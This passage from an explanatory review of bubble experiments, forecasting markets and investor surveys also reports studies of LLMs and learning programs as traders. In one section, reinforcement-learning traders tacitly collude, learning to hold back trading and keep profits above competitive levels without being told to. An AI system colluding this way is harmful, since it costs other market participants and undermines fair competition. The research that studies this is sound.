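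Since everyone has the same information about dividends, under standard theory any trading should take place near the fundamental value. Instead, prices often rose well above it and then crashed. Bao and colleagues describe larger classroom versions, with 244, 304 and 310 traders, in which a bubble and a crash occurred every time, although the students were trading for extra course credit.

Smith and his colleagues blamed the overpricing on strategic uncertainty. They argued that even when every trader has the dividend table, none of them knows how the others will use it, so a trader who understands the table perfectly may still pay too much because she hopes to resell at a higher price.

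In 2001, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott tested this explanation by banning resale. Buyers could no longer gain from someone else's mistake, but they still made many purchases that were certain to lose money, which doubt about others could not explain. Lei and colleagues suggested that some people traded because the experiment gave them nothing else to do.

Other experiments suggested that traders were confused by an asset that, unlike ordinary shares, loses value on a fixed schedule. Prices stayed much closer to fundamental value when experimenters drew the decline as a graph or described the asset as shares in a gold mine that would run out. But these explanations may also have reassured each trader that the others understood the asset. Two later experiments tried to separate these effects.

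### One person among computers

In *It is not just confusion!*, Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa compared markets of six people with markets of one person and five computer traders. The share paid exactly 12 in each of ten periods, so its fundamental value fell from 120 to 12. The computers always offered to buy and sell at that value, and the person trading with them knew this, so she would expect other prices only if she was confused.

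Before the first trade, each participant forecast the price for all ten periods. Akiyama and colleagues measured how far these forecasts were from fundamental value, as a proportion of its average. The median was 0.583 in the all-human markets and 0.315 among people trading with computers. The researchers attributed 0.315 of the all-human median (54 per cent) to confusion and the remaining 0.268 (46 per cent) to strategic uncertainty.

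The split was different for people who correctly answered all three questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the obvious answers are wrong. Their median fell from 0.570 with other people to 0.183 with computers, so strategic uncertainty accounted for 68 per cent. Among people with lower scores, the type of opponent made no significant difference. In the all-human markets, high and low scorers' forecasts were about equally far from fundamental value. The high scorers seem to have understood the asset better, but expected others to misprice it.

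The 46 per cent comes from forecasts that people made before they saw a price, so it does not measure how much strategic uncertainty contributed to the later mispricing. It may also be too high, because telling people that computers trade at the value in the table gives them a strong hint about how to use the table. That could reduce their confusion as well as their doubts about others. The figure also comes from comparing the medians of two different groups, and only 21 of the 72 people in the all-human markets had a perfect test score.

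### Knowing that the others understand

In *To See is To Believe*, Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2013) kept people on both sides of every trade and varied what the traders knew about each other. Ten people traded the 15-period share in each market. Some participants first had to calculate the fundamental value for every period, twice, and the market did not open until all their answers were right.

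In the first condition, everyone completed this training and knew that everyone else had too. In the second, all ten traders in a market had completed it but knew only that ten of the twenty people in the room had. A trader might therefore have expected about half of her rivals to be untrained. Two other conditions had no training, and in one the participants waited while others trained, to test whether extra time to think was enough to help. Each condition had six markets.

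| Condition | Average distance of price from fundamental value |
|---|---|
| Everyone trained, and everyone knows it | 18.2% |
| Everyone trained, but nobody knows that | 29.9% |
| Untrained, with a wait | 33.1% |
| Untrained, without a wait | 37.5% |

(The percentages are relative to the average fundamental value over the share's life.)

Mispricing averaged 35.3 per cent across the two untrained conditions. Training alone lowered it by 5.4 percentage points, and knowing about the others' training lowered it by another 11.7. Public knowledge therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement and removed a third of the original mispricing. About half of the original mispricing remained even when everyone knew that all the traders had passed.

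The evidence for this split is weak. The effect of public knowledge just missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.063), and the effect of training alone was not close (p = 0.272). Cheung and colleagues also acknowledge that their untrained markets were less mispriced than those in most comparable experiments, which may have made training look less effective than it is. Many of the pricing errors were also underpricing rather than bubbles. Prices in some markets stayed far below fundamental value, and the untrained markets were slightly underpriced on average.

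In both experiments, some mispricing came from doubt about other people, but the estimates for confusion differ. Confusion accounts for 54 per cent of the forecast errors in Akiyama and colleagues' comparison, while private training removed only about 15 per cent of the mispricing in Cheung and colleagues' markets. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure is based on early forecasts and the second on prices over the whole market. Training may also have left some confusion, since someone can copy the right values into a form without seeing what they imply for a sensible bid. The remaining 18.2 per cent could therefore contain both confusion and doubt, so a third is not an upper limit on the share due to strategic uncertainty.

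Understanding the asset seems to have helped participants earn more. Cheung and colleagues found that those with higher scores on the reflection test and on a test of financial knowledge had higher earnings. These gains came from other participants, since the dividends did not depend on the price and trading only moved money between participants. If everyone had improved equally, average earnings would have stayed the same.

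### Selling before the dividends arrive

In *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, Hirota and Sunder tested the effect of short horizons by running two kinds of market. When investors held the share to maturity, prices converged on the fundamental value. When investors left the market early and received a price instead of the dividends, prices were no longer tied to dividends and could settle almost anywhere. Investors then tended to predict prices by extrapolating from past ones instead of working back from the final payout.

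This supports the emphasis on short horizons in Keynes and in Allen and colleagues' model, though the laboratory prices were less orderly than the model's slow drift towards true value. If people can find the fundamental value when they expect to collect it, a general inability to value shares is a poor explanation for prices in short-horizon markets. The comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to strategic uncertainty, because a short horizon both makes the task harder and makes other people's opinions matter more.

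In *The Bubble Game* (2013), Sophie Moinas and Sébastien Pouget removed the problem of valuing the asset. Three traders are offered an asset in turn, and all of them know that it is worth nothing. Each price is ten times the previous one, so a buyer makes a large profit if the next trader buys and loses her stake if not. Traders are not told their place in the queue, although the price they see may reveal it.

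Suppose the prices can only be 1, 10 and 100. A trader offered the asset at 100 knows she is last and should refuse. A trader offered it at 10 should foresee this and refuse too, and so should the trader offered it at 1. If there is no highest price, nobody can be sure of being last, and buying can be rational. In the experiments, people often bought even when there was a highest price, and they were more likely to buy when that price was further away and ruling out buying took more steps of reasoning.

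The participants could hardly have been confused about the asset's value, but they could still have failed to follow the argument or doubted that others would follow it. In Moinas and Pouget's statistical estimates, imperfect choices played an important part, so strategic uncertainty did not account for all the buying.

### Small stakes and few traders

Participants in Akiyama and colleagues' experiment earned about 4,000 yen on average for two and a half hours, and those in Cheung and colleagues' earned about $48. Larger stakes would probably lead participants to study the dividend table more carefully. Whether they would reduce doubts about others is less clear, because a trader with more to lose has more reason to care whether her rivals have understood it. Participants in the forecasting markets could not lose money, because no forecast could earn less than zero.

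A single person can also move a small market. In one of the 2005 groups, the price fell suddenly in period 40, and Hommes thinks a participant probably mistyped a forecast. The later experiments show that bubbles also form in groups of more than six people. In real markets, some traders can borrow shares and sell them if they think the price is too high. Akiyama and colleagues did not allow this, so a trader who recognised a bubble could sell only the shares she already had.

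These markets also leave out an important part of Keynes's account, in which professionals try to anticipate the valuations of a public that knows less than they do. *Keynes's Beauty Contest in Stock Markets* notes that the experiments by Cheung and colleagues and by Akiyama and colleagues test whether traders respond to doubts about others' rationality, but not whether informed traders follow the valuations of less-informed ones. In both experiments, every trader had the same table of dividends.

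## Experiments with AI models: guessing, forecasting and trading

Researchers have also run these experiments with AI models as participants. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that responds in words, so researchers can give it the same instructions as a person. Repeating a market fifty times costs little, and the models write out reasons for their choices, though those reasons may not describe what produced the answer. Different models often behave very differently, so a finding usually applies to the few models tested rather than to AI in general.

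### Guessing against described opponents

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 sixteen versions of the number game that earlier experimenters had played with people. Each prompt described the opponents, and each model answered each version 50 times without seeing any results. In the three versions below, 18 players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The target is two-thirds of the average guess in the original human experiment.

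| | Students from various faculties | First-year economics students | Audience at game-theory conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| **Target** | **24.5** | **19.5** | **12.7** |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

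All five models guessed lower than the students, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models played in a more sophisticated way. But a lower guess is not necessarily closer to the target. Against the first group of students, Llama 4 Maverick's average guess would have missed by 21.7, while the two GPT models would have missed by about 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest against the economics students and the conference audience.

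The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. When the prompt described 23 opponents with low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 27.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 24.9. Against high scorers, they averaged 8.5 and 0.4. Both models rightly guessed lower against high scorers, but Gemini probably went too low, since even people at game-theory conferences averaged 19.0.

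This result is harder to interpret because each model was told in the prompt that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model that guessed 27.9 may have been predicting what weak players would do or imitating a weak player.

GPT-4o then sorted the models' 4,000 explanations by type of reasoning. About 56 per cent described more than one step but stopped after a finite number, and 23 per cent described a single step. Another 20 per cent either followed the steps all the way to 0 or named 0 as the equilibrium, and most of these came from Llama 4 Maverick. In the two-player versions, where 0 can never lose, none of the 500 explanations mentioned this.

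### Size, settings and apparent depth

*Strategizing with AI* found that the LLMs it tested reasoned more deeply than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, however, LLM agents reasoned less deeply than people, at level 0 or 1, although their choices moved towards equilibrium over repeated rounds much as people's do.

Model size may explain part of the difference. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Against Nagel's students, the 1-billion model averaged 53.0, no better than guessing at random. The 70-billion model averaged 34.1 and the 405-billion model 17.7.

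Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar comparison within one older model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Guesses generally fell as the models grew, but two sizes broke the pattern. When heavily compressed, the 3-billion model guessed about 0.9, which on its own would suggest very deep reasoning, but it guessed 44.5 with lighter compression and 39.2 with none.

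The largest model guessed 44.44 almost every time. Counted in steps from 50, that is barely above level 0. But 44.44 is also the highest number left after two rounds of elimination from 100. The guess alone does not show whether the model barely reasoned at all or did some correct reasoning and then gave the upper limit as its answer.

Teo also found that each model's guesses clustered at one or two points, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, widened a cluster but did not create the missing levels, so fifty copies of one model are a poor substitute for fifty people.

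Teo calls the models "static" because they seem to choose a level for a type of game and then keep it. The evidence comes from a different game, in which four players decide over ten rounds how much to put into a shared pot. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Teo's guessing game lasted only one round, so it could not show whether the models would learn to guess lower. The lack of decline in the models' contributions might reflect training that favours cooperation rather than a failure to learn about the other players.

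### Recalling the game or working it out

The number game and its answer of 0 appear in decades of economics papers, which are probably in the models' training text. Alekseenko and colleagues tried to disguise the game as a television contest in which players put stones into a pot. The main patterns remained, although Llama 4 Maverick now averaged exactly 0 in 10 of the 16 versions. Just replacing words with synonyms raised GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students from 22.2 to 33.5. These checks show that the models weren't simply responding to the game's name, but a model could still have recognised the game by its structure.

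*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) also changes the structure. In one of its games, five players sit in a ring and each asks for an amount from 1 to 20. Each player receives the amount she asks for. She also gets a bonus of 10 if her request is exactly 3 less than her left neighbour's, or a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 more than her right neighbour's. From a starting request of 20, players reasoning at levels 1, 2 and 3 ask for 17, 14 and 11.

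Subtracting 3 again is a mistake when both neighbours ask for 11, because asking for 8 earns 18 in total, while asking for 18 earns 21. A level-4 player therefore asks for 18, and players at the next five levels ask for 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Each of the first ten levels has its own number, so researchers can tell from a choice which depth of reasoning would produce it.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, all from 2026. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models stayed accurate up to ten levels. They did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves that included random mistakes. Zhang and Sarkar found that the errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from calculating a best response incorrectly.

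A trader is in the harder position because she sees what rivals have done but isn't told how they reason. These results suggest that current models can carry out many more steps of reasoning than people do, but are less reliable at judging how many the situation requires.

### Playing against recorded people

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement directly, using records of people playing the number game on the teaching platform MobLab. Each model received the group averages from earlier rounds and chose a number for the next one. The 20 models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026.

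| Model | Share of sessions won |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |

A win rate of 17 per cent would be good in a group of twenty and poor in a group of four, so these figures do not show whether the models beat the average person. They can be used to compare models, and the more capable ones did not always win more often. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, won more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than a model with only 4 billion parameters.

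Another of the benchmark's tests suggests a reason. Huang and colleagues asked each model for a first-round guess many times and measured the average distance between its guesses and people's. If a model always answered 0, its score would equal people's average guess, usually about 36 among students. GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 35.5, so they probably answered 0 or close to it.

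A model's own choices may understate how well it can predict people's. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to describe how a whole population would choose, the average distance between its answers and the human data fell from 24.9 to 6.5 across several economic games. Asking a model to forecast the crowd before it makes a move might therefore produce better play.

People seem to expect deep reasoning from LLMs. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* reports that people in a laboratory experiment with a £3 prize chose lower numbers against LLMs than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. In a large group, 0 would usually lose to the models tested so far. It is a better choice with three players, because it wins whenever both opponents choose the same higher number.

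### Six copies of the same forecaster

Saxena and colleagues replaced the people in the 2008 forecasting experiment with LLMs. As before, six forecasters' predictions set the price of a share worth 60, and each earned up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human participants, along with past prices and their own recent answers. Each model had to justify its forecast before giving a number.

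The 15 models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash. Saxena and colleagues first ran markets each with six copies of the same model and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
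| OLMO3-7B-Think | 100% | 608% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| People | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The other seven models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, never produced a bubble, but most of their forecasts were biased and their prices wandered. GPT-4o mini's market was overpriced by 26 per cent on average.

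Saxena and colleagues think that bubbles require models of middling ability. A weak model forecasts a price close to the last one. A more capable model detects that the rise is accelerating and extrapolates it, which pushes the price up further. The strongest models calculate that the share is worth 60 and keep forecasting that price. In support of this, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning mode. The pattern doesn't hold strictly, though, because o3 produced a bubble every time.

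If all six forecasters in these markets are copies of one model and calculate the fundamental value of 60, each is rewarded for forecasting it, which makes it easier to keep the price at 60 than it may seem. Such a market doesn't test whether the model would notice other forecasters departing from 60, or whether it would still forecast 60 if they did.

### Mixing the models

The next market had six different models. Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think had always produced bubbles on their own, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or near 60, and R1-Llama and Gemma had made biased forecasts without a bubble. Saxena and colleagues ran this market 50 times, changing only the random numbers that affect the models' answers.

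Bubbles formed in 52 per cent of the runs, although only two of the six models tended to produce them. The market stayed calm throughout in 30 per cent of the runs, and in 18 per cent it was volatile without reaching the threshold for a bubble. In 12 per cent of the runs, the market was fairly calm for 25 periods and then became volatile, so the first half of a run was a poor guide to the second.

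The price went much above 650 in some of these markets, so the two models that had stayed near 60 must have changed their forecasts. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000, and the price could not have risen that far if two of the six forecasts had stayed at 60. Saxena and colleagues tested only one such mixture, so the 52 per cent is weak evidence of how often bubbles would form with other models. When five of the six forecasters were Qwen3-14B, a bubble formed every time.

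### One forecaster among trend followers

Saxena and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether predicting other forecasters helps. Each of their markets had five copies of Qwen3-14B and a sixth forecaster, either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini.

| Sixth forecaster | Its average points per period | Average points for each Qwen3-14B | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
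| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Both newcomers began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini became a trend follower gradually, first blending the fundamental value with the recent trend and then dropping the fundamental value altogether. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to write about what the other forecasters were probably doing. It estimated their predictions, worked out the price these would produce, and forecast that price. In the terms of the number game, it was best-responding to trend followers.

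Gemini-3-Flash earned about two-thirds more than GPT-5 Mini, a statistically significant difference. It still earned only 41 per cent of the maximum, because understanding how the others forecast was not enough to predict exactly when the price would turn. It also made the market less stable. With Gemini-3-Flash present, the average bubble rose and fell faster than in a market of six copies of Qwen3-14B, where it took 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to lose half its height. With GPT-5 Mini, it rose and fell more slowly than in the Qwen-only market.

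Saxena and colleagues describe Gemini-3-Flash as exploiting the other models, but that is too strong, because forecasters earned points for their own accuracy and did not take points from one another. If all six had predicted the price perfectly, each would have earned 1,300 points. The experiment shows that anticipating other forecasters can improve a forecast. It cannot show how much of that gain would remain if rivals did the same, because its rules left out the competition for limited profit that causes crowding.

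Gemini-3-Flash also had information that Qwen3-14B seemed to lack. Its explanations sometimes included the price-setting formula, which was not in the instructions. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models directly, Gemini-3-Flash, o3, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify the original experiment and its main result. None could give the height of the human bubbles, and none copied the human prices. Still, some of Gemini-3-Flash's success may have come from recalling how the market worked rather than inferring its rivals' behaviour.

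### When the models trade

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, let LLMs place orders in a market based on the one Vernon Smith and his colleagues used. They tested 14 models in markets of 20 identical agents, and also ran markets that paired two models, with 12 agents of each. Every agent started with 100 in cash and four shares. Each period, a share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability and cash earned 5 per cent. After 20 periods, the market bought back all shares at a fixed price. These rules kept the fundamental value at 14 throughout (the average dividend of 0.7 divided by 0.05) and removed the steady decline that had confused people in the original design.

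Bubbles still appeared. The agents forecast that recent price changes would continue, and they tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost value (the disposition effect). Their trades followed their stated forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually do. As in human markets, trading was heavier when the agents' price forecasts differed more.

Each agent also kept files of plans and lessons, which it updated before trading. Ouyang and Sui compared the notes from bubbles with those from calmer markets. During bubbles, agents wrote about chasing momentum and riding the bubble, which meant holding an overpriced share and planning to sell it before its price fell. This is the speculation Keynes described, and it is hard to attribute to ignorance of the share's value.

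Text about riding bubbles is common in the models' training data, so an agent might write such a note after choosing to buy for some other reason. Ouyang and Sui found that the notes were consistent with the agents' forecasts and orders, which supports but does not prove that the notes gave the real reasons. They got stronger evidence by changing the prompts. Bubbles shrank when the instructions discouraged particular habits, such as extrapolating from past prices, and grew when the instructions encouraged them. The habits therefore affected prices, but the size of a bubble in such an experiment also depends on the prompt's wording.

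### Following other traders

In 2025, the economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used LLMs to repeat an experiment that others had run with finance professionals. Each trader in turn received a private hint about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done, and decided whether to buy, sell or stay out. Traders herd when they ignore their own hints and copy the earlier trades. The LLMs herded less than the professionals had because they relied more on their hints.

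This result need not conflict with the trend-chasing in Ouyang and Sui's markets, because the two tasks reward different things. In the herding experiment, each trader has useful private information, and the asset pays its true value at the end. In the trading market, everyone has the same facts about dividends, so a trader who wants to beat the others has to predict prices. Hansen and Lee found that their models could herd when it was the profitable choice, if the prompt explicitly told them to maximise profit.

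Results also differ between models. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier studies in which older LLMs produced fewer bubbles than people, and another in which newer reasoning models stayed close to fundamental value. They found both patterns in their own experiments, but some models overpriced the share far more than people did. Even a single model's effect could depend on the other traders, as Gemini-3-Flash held the price at 60 among copies of itself but sharpened the bubble among trend followers.

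### Learning not to compete

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied AI traders that learned from profits, through reinforcement learning, instead of from text. Several programs with the same private information traded repeatedly in a market like Kyle's. They learned to trade less aggressively and kept their profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

This can happen in two ways. In the first, there is little noise trading, so an unusually large order moves the price enough for the other programs to react. They trade aggressively for a while, which removes the profit from placing the large order, and each program learns that it earns more by trading less aggressively. Economists recognise this as the way a cartel can sustain itself without a contract.

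Heavy noise trading hides large orders, so retaliation no longer works, but the programs can still end up trading too little because of a flaw in how they learn. If a good large order loses money through bad luck, the program gives it a low rating and rarely tries it again, so the rating stays too low. After a lucky profit, the program keeps repeating the order until the average profit corrects the rating. Over time, the remaining errors mostly underrate large orders, and if all the programs share this bias, they all trade cautiously.

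AI traders compete their profits away in *The Limits of AI Trading*, but the model limits how much programs can affect one another's rewards, which leaves little room for retaliation. A few large traders in a thinly traded share are closer to Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market, while many small traders are closer to the market in *The Limits of AI Trading*. Reinforcement-learning programs of this kind also need a very large number of rounds under unchanging rules, whereas Gemini-3-Flash changed its method within 50 periods. In a real market, conditions may change before such programs have learned to hold back.

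## Surveys: what investors believe about other investors

In most of the experiments, researchers had to infer people's beliefs about one another from their choices. With surveys, researchers can ask real investors directly. Most surveys of investors, like those of professional forecasters, cover only what respondents expect the market to do. A few also cover what respondents think other investors expect, and researchers have used the answers to study whether investors follow the crowd or trade against it.

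### Twenty years of Shiller's questions

Robert Shiller has surveyed US investors since 1989. Every month since July 2001, a survey firm has mailed his questions to 500 high-income individuals and 500 investment firms, aiming for 20 to 50 replies from each group. In *Speculating on Higher-Order Beliefs*, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan (2025) used the replies to study what they call non-fundamental speculation, or taking a position that conflicts with one's own valuation of the market. Their 2024 working paper covers 6,688 replies from individuals and 5,591 from institutions.

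Two of the statements test for this directly. In one, the respondent expects a substantial drop in prices eventually but advises being "relatively heavily invested in stocks for the time being", because prices will probably rise for a while first. The other describes the reverse, a temporary fall before an eventual rise.

| Answer | Individuals | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Many people are very optimistic, and I must be careful not to be influenced | 59% | 52% |
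| Many people are very pessimistic, and I must be careful not to be influenced | 62% | 62% |
| Prices will eventually drop, but hold a lot of stocks for now | 35% | 33% |
| Prices will eventually rise, but hold fewer stocks for now | 35% | 32% |
| Stocks are too expensive compared with fundamental value | 37% | 30% |
| Stocks are too cheap compared with fundamental value | 11% | 19% |
| Speculation or overreaction caused the trend of the past six months | 52% | 37% |
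| Fundamentals caused the trend of the past six months | 24% | 28% |

Only about 8 per cent of individuals and 7 per cent of institutions agreed with both pieces of advice. That means about 62 per cent of individuals and 58 per cent of institutions recommended a position that went against their own long-run forecast. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan conclude that such speculation is normal in the US stock market and not limited to bubbles.

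Because respondents did not have to explain why they thought prices would keep rising or falling for a while, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan infer the reason by comparing answers from different months. They built an index, from −2 to 2, of how optimistic respondents thought others were. When its monthly average was one point higher, respondents expected the market to return about 1.6 percentage points more over the next month but 2.1 points less over the next year. They were also more likely to call stocks overvalued. This suggests that they expected other people's optimism to grow before it faded.

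Economic news seems to trigger this pattern. When a quarter's news was one standard deviation better than expected, the market rose by an extra 1.68 per cent. Respondents raised their forecast for the next month by 0.49 points but lowered the one for the next year by 0.56 points. They behaved as if about a third of the market's rise was an overreaction that would continue briefly and then reverse.

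But the short-term part of the pattern appears only in comparisons between months. Within a single month, respondents who saw more optimism around them expected almost the same one-month return as everyone else. Good news or rising prices could therefore have changed both answers without one belief causing the other. The wording is also a problem, because a statement about being careful not to follow the crowd is easy to agree with. At least 21 per cent of individuals agreed with both the optimism and the pessimism statements. If some people tend to agree with whatever they read, the percentages advising speculation are also too high.

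Trading on the average respondent's short-term forecast would have lost money. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan tested a strategy that bought or sold the market each month in proportion to that forecast, and its Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate divided by volatility) was −0.29. Pessimism may explain part of the loss. Individuals on average expected the next month's return to be 0.3 percentage points below that of Treasury bills, so the strategy would often have bet against a market that rose over the period. Returns also tended to be lower after respondents had raised their forecasts, although this was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

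### Speculators who misjudge the other traders

To explain the survey answers, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan built a model with two kinds of trader, speculators and arbitrageurs. On average, both judge the company's prospects correctly, and arbitrageurs also understand how everyone else trades. Speculators believe all the other traders value the share by its future dividends, without thinking about resale. They also believe these traders overestimate how long good times will last.

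Suppose the business has a strength of 1 today and keeps 60 per cent of its strength from each period to the next. Future dividends should then average 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, which add up to 1.5. Speculators know this, but they think other traders expect 70 per cent to survive, which would make the share worth 2.33 to those traders. The other traders are less optimistic than that, so the price is below 2.33, say 1.8.

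A speculator who sees a price of 1.8 thinks the share is overvalued, but by less than she expected. She concludes that other traders have not fully absorbed the good news and will pay more once they do, so she buys. She wrongly attributes the price to less sophisticated investors, when speculators like her are holding it above 1.5. Arbitrageurs sell to these speculators, the rush of buyers they expected does not arrive, and the price drifts back. Speculators lose money on average.

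In this example, news moves the price by 1.8 units instead of the 1.5 it would if everyone understood the market, making the price 20 per cent more volatile. Bad news likewise makes the price fall too far. Allen and colleagues, and Bacchetta and van Wincoop, found that higher-order beliefs mostly weakened the response of prices to news, but the traders in their models were right about how others behave. Prices overreact here because the speculators are wrong about how others behave.

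Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan then let speculators reason more deeply, using a version of level-k reasoning. A speculator who reasons one level deeper knows that others buy to resell, and expects a price of 1.8. But the other speculators also reason one level deeper, so she might see a price of 1.6 and again conclude that they have not yet absorbed the news. The price gets closer to 1.5 with each further level, and in the limit the speculation disappears. Arbitrageurs make money because they reason one step further than the speculators, but they earn less as the speculators reason more deeply, because less mispricing remains.

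In the model, a mistaken belief about other traders is enough to produce the survey answers, but this does not show that respondents hold that belief. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan say they worked backwards from the answers, and they discuss other explanations that fit part of the evidence, such as investors expecting others to chase past returns.

### Changing what investors think others expect

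Investors who think others are optimistic may also differ in many other ways, so a survey cannot easily show whether that belief affects what they buy. Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024), in *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, addressed this problem by giving randomly chosen investors different information.

In November 2023, 3,372 working Americans who owned stocks, recruited through the online platform Prolific, took part in a survey. Each participant gave probabilities for ten ranges of change in the S&P 500 over a 12-month period, then did the same for what other investors might expect. On average, participants expected a rise of 3.4 per cent and thought others expected 3.8 per cent.

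Gorodnichenko and Yin split the participants into three groups of about 1,120. One group received no information. Another read that company earnings had grown about 2 per cent in the past year, below the ten-year average of 7.5 per cent. The third read that other participants expected the index to return 3.21 per cent, below its past average of 9 per cent. All participants then gave their expectations again.

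| Information | Effect on own expectation | Effect on what they thought others expected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak earnings growth | −1.18 points | −1.21 points |
| Others' modest expectations | −0.22 points | −1.37 points |

Gorodnichenko and Yin meant the earnings news to change mainly people's own expectations, but on average it changed their beliefs about others' expectations just as much. The news about other participants separated the two better, since its effect on people's own expectations was not statistically different from zero.

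Three months later, 2,151 of the participants reported what they owned. Gorodnichenko and Yin estimated how much the information had changed each person's beliefs and related those changes to the share of total wealth in individual stocks, stock funds and derivatives. Raising a person's own expectation by 10 points increased this share by 14.6 percentage points, while raising what she thought others expected by 10 points reduced it by 14.2 points, in each case with the other belief held fixed.

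Those figures are much larger than the effects in the experiment, because the information moved beliefs by little more than one point on average. For a one-point change, the effects are an increase of about 1.5 points and a decrease of about 1.4 points, from an average share of 23 per cent. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.3 to −2.5 points for the effect of others' expectations.

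Comparing the groups directly gives a simpler check. After adjusting for earlier holdings and other characteristics, those who learned of others' modest expectations held about 1 point more in these assets than the group that received no information, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. The group that read about earnings held 0.3 points more, which could easily be chance. The main estimates predict almost no change for this group, since the effects of the fall in its own expectations and the fall in what it thought others expected should cancel out.

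People's own expectations and their beliefs about what others expect must be studied together because they tend to move together. When Gorodnichenko and Yin included only one of the two, its estimated effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. A study that records only people's own expectations can therefore understate how much those expectations matter.

The differences in beliefs had disappeared by the time participants reported their holdings. Gorodnichenko and Yin suggest that financial information loses most of its relevance within three months. People may have traded soon after the survey and then left their portfolios alone, since the typical participant made only five trades a year. The holdings data are also self-reported rather than taken from account records.

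### A panel that points the other way

In *Second-order Beliefs and the Individual Investor*, Egan, Merkle and Weber (2014) found that panel members who thought other investors were more optimistic put more into stocks, even after controlling for the members' own expectations of risk and return.

The participants were affluent British clients of an online stockbroker owned by Barclays. They answered the survey every three months from September 2008 to December 2009, a period that included the worst of the financial crisis and the start of the recovery. In an earlier version of the study, which is part of Merkle's *Investor Beliefs and Actions* (2011), the researchers measured investment by asking people to divide a fixed sum between the stock market and a riskless asset.

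The results may differ because Egan and colleagues compared people whose beliefs already differed, whereas Gorodnichenko and Yin changed beliefs at random. An optimistic person may buy more stocks and also assume others share her optimism. This happened in the American sample. Before anyone received information, people who thought others expected one point more had 0.21 points more of their financial assets in stocks and similar investments, but the relationship disappeared once Gorodnichenko and Yin accounted for people's own expectations.

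Egan and colleagues also accounted for people's own expectations, but a survey answer measures optimism only roughly. If people project their own mood onto others, their answers about other investors may reflect some optimism that their answers about their own views did not. That could produce a positive relationship even if beliefs about others had no effect.

Random assignment cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Gorodnichenko and Yin measured investments as a share of total wealth, the relationship was slightly negative even before they gave anyone information. The two samples may have contained different kinds of investors.

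Investors may also draw different conclusions from other people's optimism. Someone who expects optimistic investors to buy next month has a reason to buy today, but someone who thinks they have already bought does not, and may see the price as too high.

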